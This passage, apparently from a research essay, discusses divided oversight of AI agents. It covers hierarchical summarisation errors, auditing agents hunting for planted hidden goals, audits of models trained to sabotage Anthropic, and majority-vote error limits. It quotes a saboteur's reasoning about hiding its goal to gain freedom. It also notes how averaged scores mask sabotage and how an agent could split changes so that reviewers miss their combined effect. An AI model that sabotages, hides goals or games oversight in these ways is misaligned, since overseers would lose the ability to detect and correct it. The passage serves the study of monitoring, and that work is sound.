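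The human judges compared each summary only with the text it was made from, either a section of the book or a set of lower-level summaries, so they could supervise the model without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting each judgement from someone who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

For the final test, two people did read each of 40 popular books from 2020. They gave more than 5% of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15% a score of 5, but the average was well below that of summaries written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single level. Errors had accumulated from level to level, and a person who compares a summary only with those below it can't tell if one of them is false. An accurate summary of a false summary would get a good score, much as accurate notes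 passed on a wrong balance in the ledger experiment.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand, meaning he wants to dance with her. The model saw only that passage and summaries of earlier ones, and wrote in its summary that he was asking for her hand in marriage. A person checking the summary against the same passage could easily have accepted that reading.

Reading the whole chapter would have cleared up that mistake, but other context is harder to supply. A detail in a mystery may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later. Resentment between two characters may build up through remarks that are each too minor for a chapter summary, so a major theme never reaches the top-level summary. Today's context windows can hold an entire novel, but overseers now also have to judge thousands of records of a model's behaviour, which don't fit.

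### Many investigations of one model

An alignment audit checks whether a model has aims or habits its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes agents that run such audits, and tests one of them on a model in which researchers had planted a hidden goal. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of individual investigations.

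The agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Anthropic therefore ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. A new investigation doesn't start with the previous one's fixation, so the result is some evidence for using fresh overseers.

But each investigator could examine the whole model, so the gain came from repeated attempts at the same job rather than from dividing it. If each investigation independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 43% (1 − 0.87⁴). The combining agent could therefore have produced this result without piecing together clues that meant nothing separately. Pooling also took more computation, and Anthropic didn't compare it with a single investigation given the same amount. Anthropic had developed the agents on the same hidden-goal test it used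 to measure them, so they could succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested an audit divided more like factored oversight. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per audit. Each conversation got its own summary and scores, which were combined into an overall report and a set of averages.

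The individual summaries almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report missed two of the three saboteurs. In one conversation, a saboteur it missed correctly refused to release another AI model without authorisation. But the saboteur wrote in its reasoning that "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic", and that refusing might win it more freedom for later sabotage. The overall report omitted this unusually clear evidence.

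Averages can hide such evidence too. Suppose a saboteur gets a suspicion score of 2 out of 10 in 2,079 conversations and 10 in the other 21. Its average is 2.08, so a harmless but erratic model that always scores 3 looks more suspicious. Treutlein and colleagues' harmless models were unusually erratic, and the automated audit would have caught all three saboteurs if it had compared them with Anthropic's public model instead. A human auditor still identified all five models correctly within two hours by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

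Each overseer of a single conversation had the context it needed, and the loss happened when their findings were combined. In the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, agents also made far more mistakes with several documents than with one. A system for divided oversight could pass its most alarming findings upwards unchanged instead of summarising them, as the human auditor in effect did. That would not help with a flaw that looks harmless in each conversation. Treutlein and colleagues didn't test this case, because their saboteurs were not trained to hide.

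Sometimes no overseer sees the relevant behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour about 37% of the time, even with up to ten guesses. One model praised the work of Anthropic researchers and gave everyone else normal feedback, so an agent that never mentioned Anthropic would not see the behaviour. With another tool, the model wrote messages that a user might send. Some were written as if by Anthropic researchers, and sending these back to the model revealed the behaviour.

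The best tools raised average success to just over 50%. Some other tools reliably produced evidence of the hidden behaviour but didn't improve the audits much. Agents tried a useful tool only five to ten times, followed false leads, or saw the behaviour and didn't recognise its importance. Better access to information would therefore fix only some of the failures. The same is true of CooperBench, where agents often ignored what their partners had told them.

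### Two safe changes that pay a customer twice

Suppose the online shop gives every refund a number, and the bank ignores any request whose number it has already received. Two agents change the code at the same time.

The first agent changes the shop's code to resend a refund request if the bank hasn't replied within ten seconds. Its reviewer checks the existing code, sees that a repeated request keeps the same number, and approves the change because the bank will ignore the duplicate. The second agent changes the code to give every request a new number so that staff can find each one in the records. Its reviewer checks the existing code, sees that the shop requests each refund only once, and approves the change.

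Later, the bank pays a €20 refund, but its reply gets lost. The table shows what happens next.

| Retries after ten seconds | New number for each request | Customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | €20 |
| Yes | No | €20 |
| No | Yes | €20 |
| Yes | Yes | €40 or more |

Both reviewers were right about the change they reviewed. If the first agent had made the shop retry with the wrong amount, its reviewer could have found the mistake in that change alone. But the double payment results from the two changes together, so neither reviewer could have found it by examining only one of them, however carefully. Tests for each change would also pass, and if the agents edited different files, Git would report no conflict.

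Overseers could check the changes in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, and some faults appear only when three changes are combined, which adds another 1,140 combinations. Most combinations contain unrelated changes, so the difficulty is knowing which ones to check. Carlini's agents could search for faulty pairs of files only because they had a working compiler for comparison.

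Reviewing one change at a time makes the problem easier. If the retry is already in the code when the second review begins, the reviewer can find it by searching for everything that uses the refund number. Reviewing changes one by one takes longer, though, and would seriously delay a project as large as Cursor's browser.

A faster method is for each reviewer to write down what their approval depends on. The first would write that a refund must keep the same number every time the shop sends it, and the second that the shop must send each refund only once. An overseer could notice both conflicts from those two sentences and a description of each change, without opening the code. This works only if the reviewers recognise their own assumptions. Nothing forces a reviewer to mention that the bank ignores duplicates, whereas Lean rejects a proof that ignores a lemma's conditions.

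Song's test of fresh reviewers suggests that contextual errors, which concern whether a piece of work suits its intended setting, are harder to find than factual ones. Song planted several types of error, and a reviewer in a fresh session found 48% of the factual errors but only 13% of the contextual ones. A reviewer in the original session, with the full history, found 18% of the contextual errors. Song didn't test whether the difference between the two reviewers was more than chance, but both missed most of the contextual errors.

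The danger is greater if the agent making the changes is untrustworthy. An agent that wanted to cause the double payment could make the two changes in separate requests, each with a sensible explanation. If the overseers divide the review by request, the agent has in effect chosen what each of them can see.

### Where the comparison with ordinary tasks holds

Most experiments on divided work measured how well agents perform tasks. Overseeing work differs from performing it in ways that could make division either safer or riskier. The best reason to expect it to be safer is that overseers mostly read. If two writers round differently, the checkout and the invoice won't match, whereas two reviewers who disagree about rounding just leave two different comments. Yan accepts parallel readers but not parallel writers for the same reason.

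Every part of a program has to work, but checking can also succeed when most of the overseers find nothing, because one overseer is enough to discover a flaw that is visible in one part. That discovery can still be lost when the findings are combined, as often happened in Treutlein and colleagues' audits.

A fresh overseer may also avoid the author's assumptions, as Cognition hopes Devin Review will. Khullar and colleagues found signs of this in both safety judgements and ratings of bug fixes. In one simulation, a model handling company email leaked confidential documents. The Claude model they tested sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it appeared to have taken the action itself. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common. In another test, models were up to five times as likely to approve code that followed a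 malicious instruction when they judged it as their own.

The bias arose mainly when the action appeared in the model's own earlier turn, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced that action. Telling a model that it had written the code didn't produce the bias alone, and longer reasoning didn't reliably remove it. A new conversation with the same model is therefore a safeguard, even though both instances have the same training. A developer who tests an overseer on other models' mistakes may overestimate how well it will judge its own.

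But an overseer also has to know what to look at. An agent performing a task gets some help with this, because missing information often causes a visible failure. If the refund code reads from a database column that doesn't exist, the program stops and the agent investigates. An overseer who lacks the same fact may find nothing wrong, and a report of no problems looks the same whether the code is safe or the overseer missed something. So good results on tasks with tests probably make divided oversight look more reliable than it would be.

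Giving every overseer more material can make oversight worse, as extra code did for Kumar's reviewers. Overseers can search for themselves, but they still need a reason to suspect something. For example, the agents in *AuditBench* could have mentioned Anthropic to the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but they did not.

An overseer may also have to rely on the overseen agent to explain the task, and that agent could leave something out by accident. If compaction has removed the owner's instruction to leave the invoices alone, an overseer that learns the task from the agent's summary will approve changes to the invoices. The agent could also mislead the overseer on purpose, which a subagent in an ordinary coding task has little reason to do. Overseers should therefore get the original request from the harness and be able to open the original files. In Ao and colleagues' small experiment,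 a fresh reviewer made better decisions only when it could read the records behind the reports.

Some knowledge isn't in any of those files. An agent that has worked on the shop for weeks may have learned that the bank often loses its replies on Monday mornings. It would worry about retries at once, while a fresh overseer would see a rare error that hardly matters. The overseer could ask, but only if it knew the question was worth asking. The 41 programmers in relay faced a similar difficulty, since none of them had enough time to learn how the whole program worked.

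A project could use both kinds of overseer, with one following the work over a long period and fresh ones checking individual changes. The long-serving overseer would know the project's history and so be more likely to notice the double payment, but it could also come to share the author's assumptions, and its long context would impair its performance. Cursor combined reviewers in a similar way, but Lin gives no figures for how much each kind contributed.

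### Why more overseers need not help

If single overseers are unreliable, one remedy is to ask several and follow the majority. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistake. Anchan and Sen analyse this for repeated answers from one model, and the same arithmetic applies to overseers that judge whether a change is safe.

Let ε be the chance that one overseer is wrong. In a simple model of shared mistakes, called a common shock, all the overseers give the same judgement with probability ρ, and otherwise they judge independently. The number ρ is then also the correlation between any two overseers' errors. For an odd number N of overseers, the chance that the majority is wrong is

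E(N) = ρε + (1 − ρ) × P(more than half of N independent overseers are wrong)

If ε is below one half, the last probability falls towards zero as N grows. The shared mistakes remain, so the error approaches ρε, which is 0.06 when ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2.

| Overseers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 19.0% |
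| 11 | 7.8% | 12.3% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 6.0% |

Voting among 21 overseers reduces the error from 30% to about 8%. Adding another 80 reduces it by only two more percentage points, and no number of overseers gets it below 6%. To go lower, the overseers would have to share fewer mistakes, for example because they run on different models or can open different files.

The 6% limit also depends on how the overseers' mistakes overlap. Anchan and Sen show that with other patterns of overlap, the same error rate and correlation could give any limit from zero to about 51%. Suppose about half of all changes are hard, and each overseer is wrong slightly more than half the time on those and 9% of the time on the rest. The average error is still about 30% and the correlation about 0.2, but a majority vote in a large group would be right about nearly every easy change and wrong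 about nearly every hard one. Measuring ε and ρ on a set of examples is therefore not enough to know how safe a large group would be.

When overseers usually miss a kind of flaw, majority voting makes the result worse. If each misses it 70% of the time and ρ is still 0.2, a majority vote of a large group misses it 94% of the time. The fresh reviewers in Song's experiment missed 87% of contextual errors, so a majority vote would be a poor way to find them.

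A different rule is to investigate whenever any overseer raises an alarm. With ε = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, three overseers would then miss 8.2% of flaws, compared with 23.3% under majority voting. However, this rule produces more false alarms. If each overseer independently objects to 10% of good changes, at least one of three overseers would object to 27% of them. A person or model has to sort the real alarms from the false ones, and may lack context too. Even with perfect sorting, the share of missed flaws can't fall below the same 6%.

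Neither rule can recover information that no overseer received. If 101 reviewers see the retry and the old code but not the new way of numbering requests, they can all reason perfectly and still approve the change, so a single reviewer who sees both changes is more likely to prevent the double payment than they are.

### Checking the work at each handoff

A handoff is a convenient point to add a fresh overseer, since the work is already passing to a new context. Anchan and Sen's model includes such a verifier. It would catch a share q of failed steps, but with probability r it fails for the same reason as the agent that did the work. It therefore catches a share q(1 − r), and each catch leads to one retry.

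Suppose an agent fails on 10% of steps, retries are as reliable as first attempts, and q is 0.8. An agent that checks its own work in the same context might share the cause of half its failures, so r = 0.5. It would then catch 40% of its failures and lower the failure rate to 6.4%. A fresh verifier that shared only a fifth of the causes would catch 64% and lower the rate to 4.2%. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out cases where a verifier spoils correct work, as GPT-5.5 did in Xiang and colleagues' experiment.

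Fresh verifiers are more valuable at handoffs only if r is smaller there than in the agent's own context, a hypothesis Anchan and Sen call "plausible and not established". They propose testing it by using the same verifier prompt on the same outputs in both positions. Khullar and colleagues ran a similar test with bug fixes, but their models had written each fix in one response, so there was no long history or handoff note.

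The verifier's position also matters less if the verifier receives the wrong material. In the ledger experiment, a fresh verifier would have needed the previous note and the five transactions that followed it to catch a new mistake. If the previous note was already wrong, the verifier would have confirmed the error.
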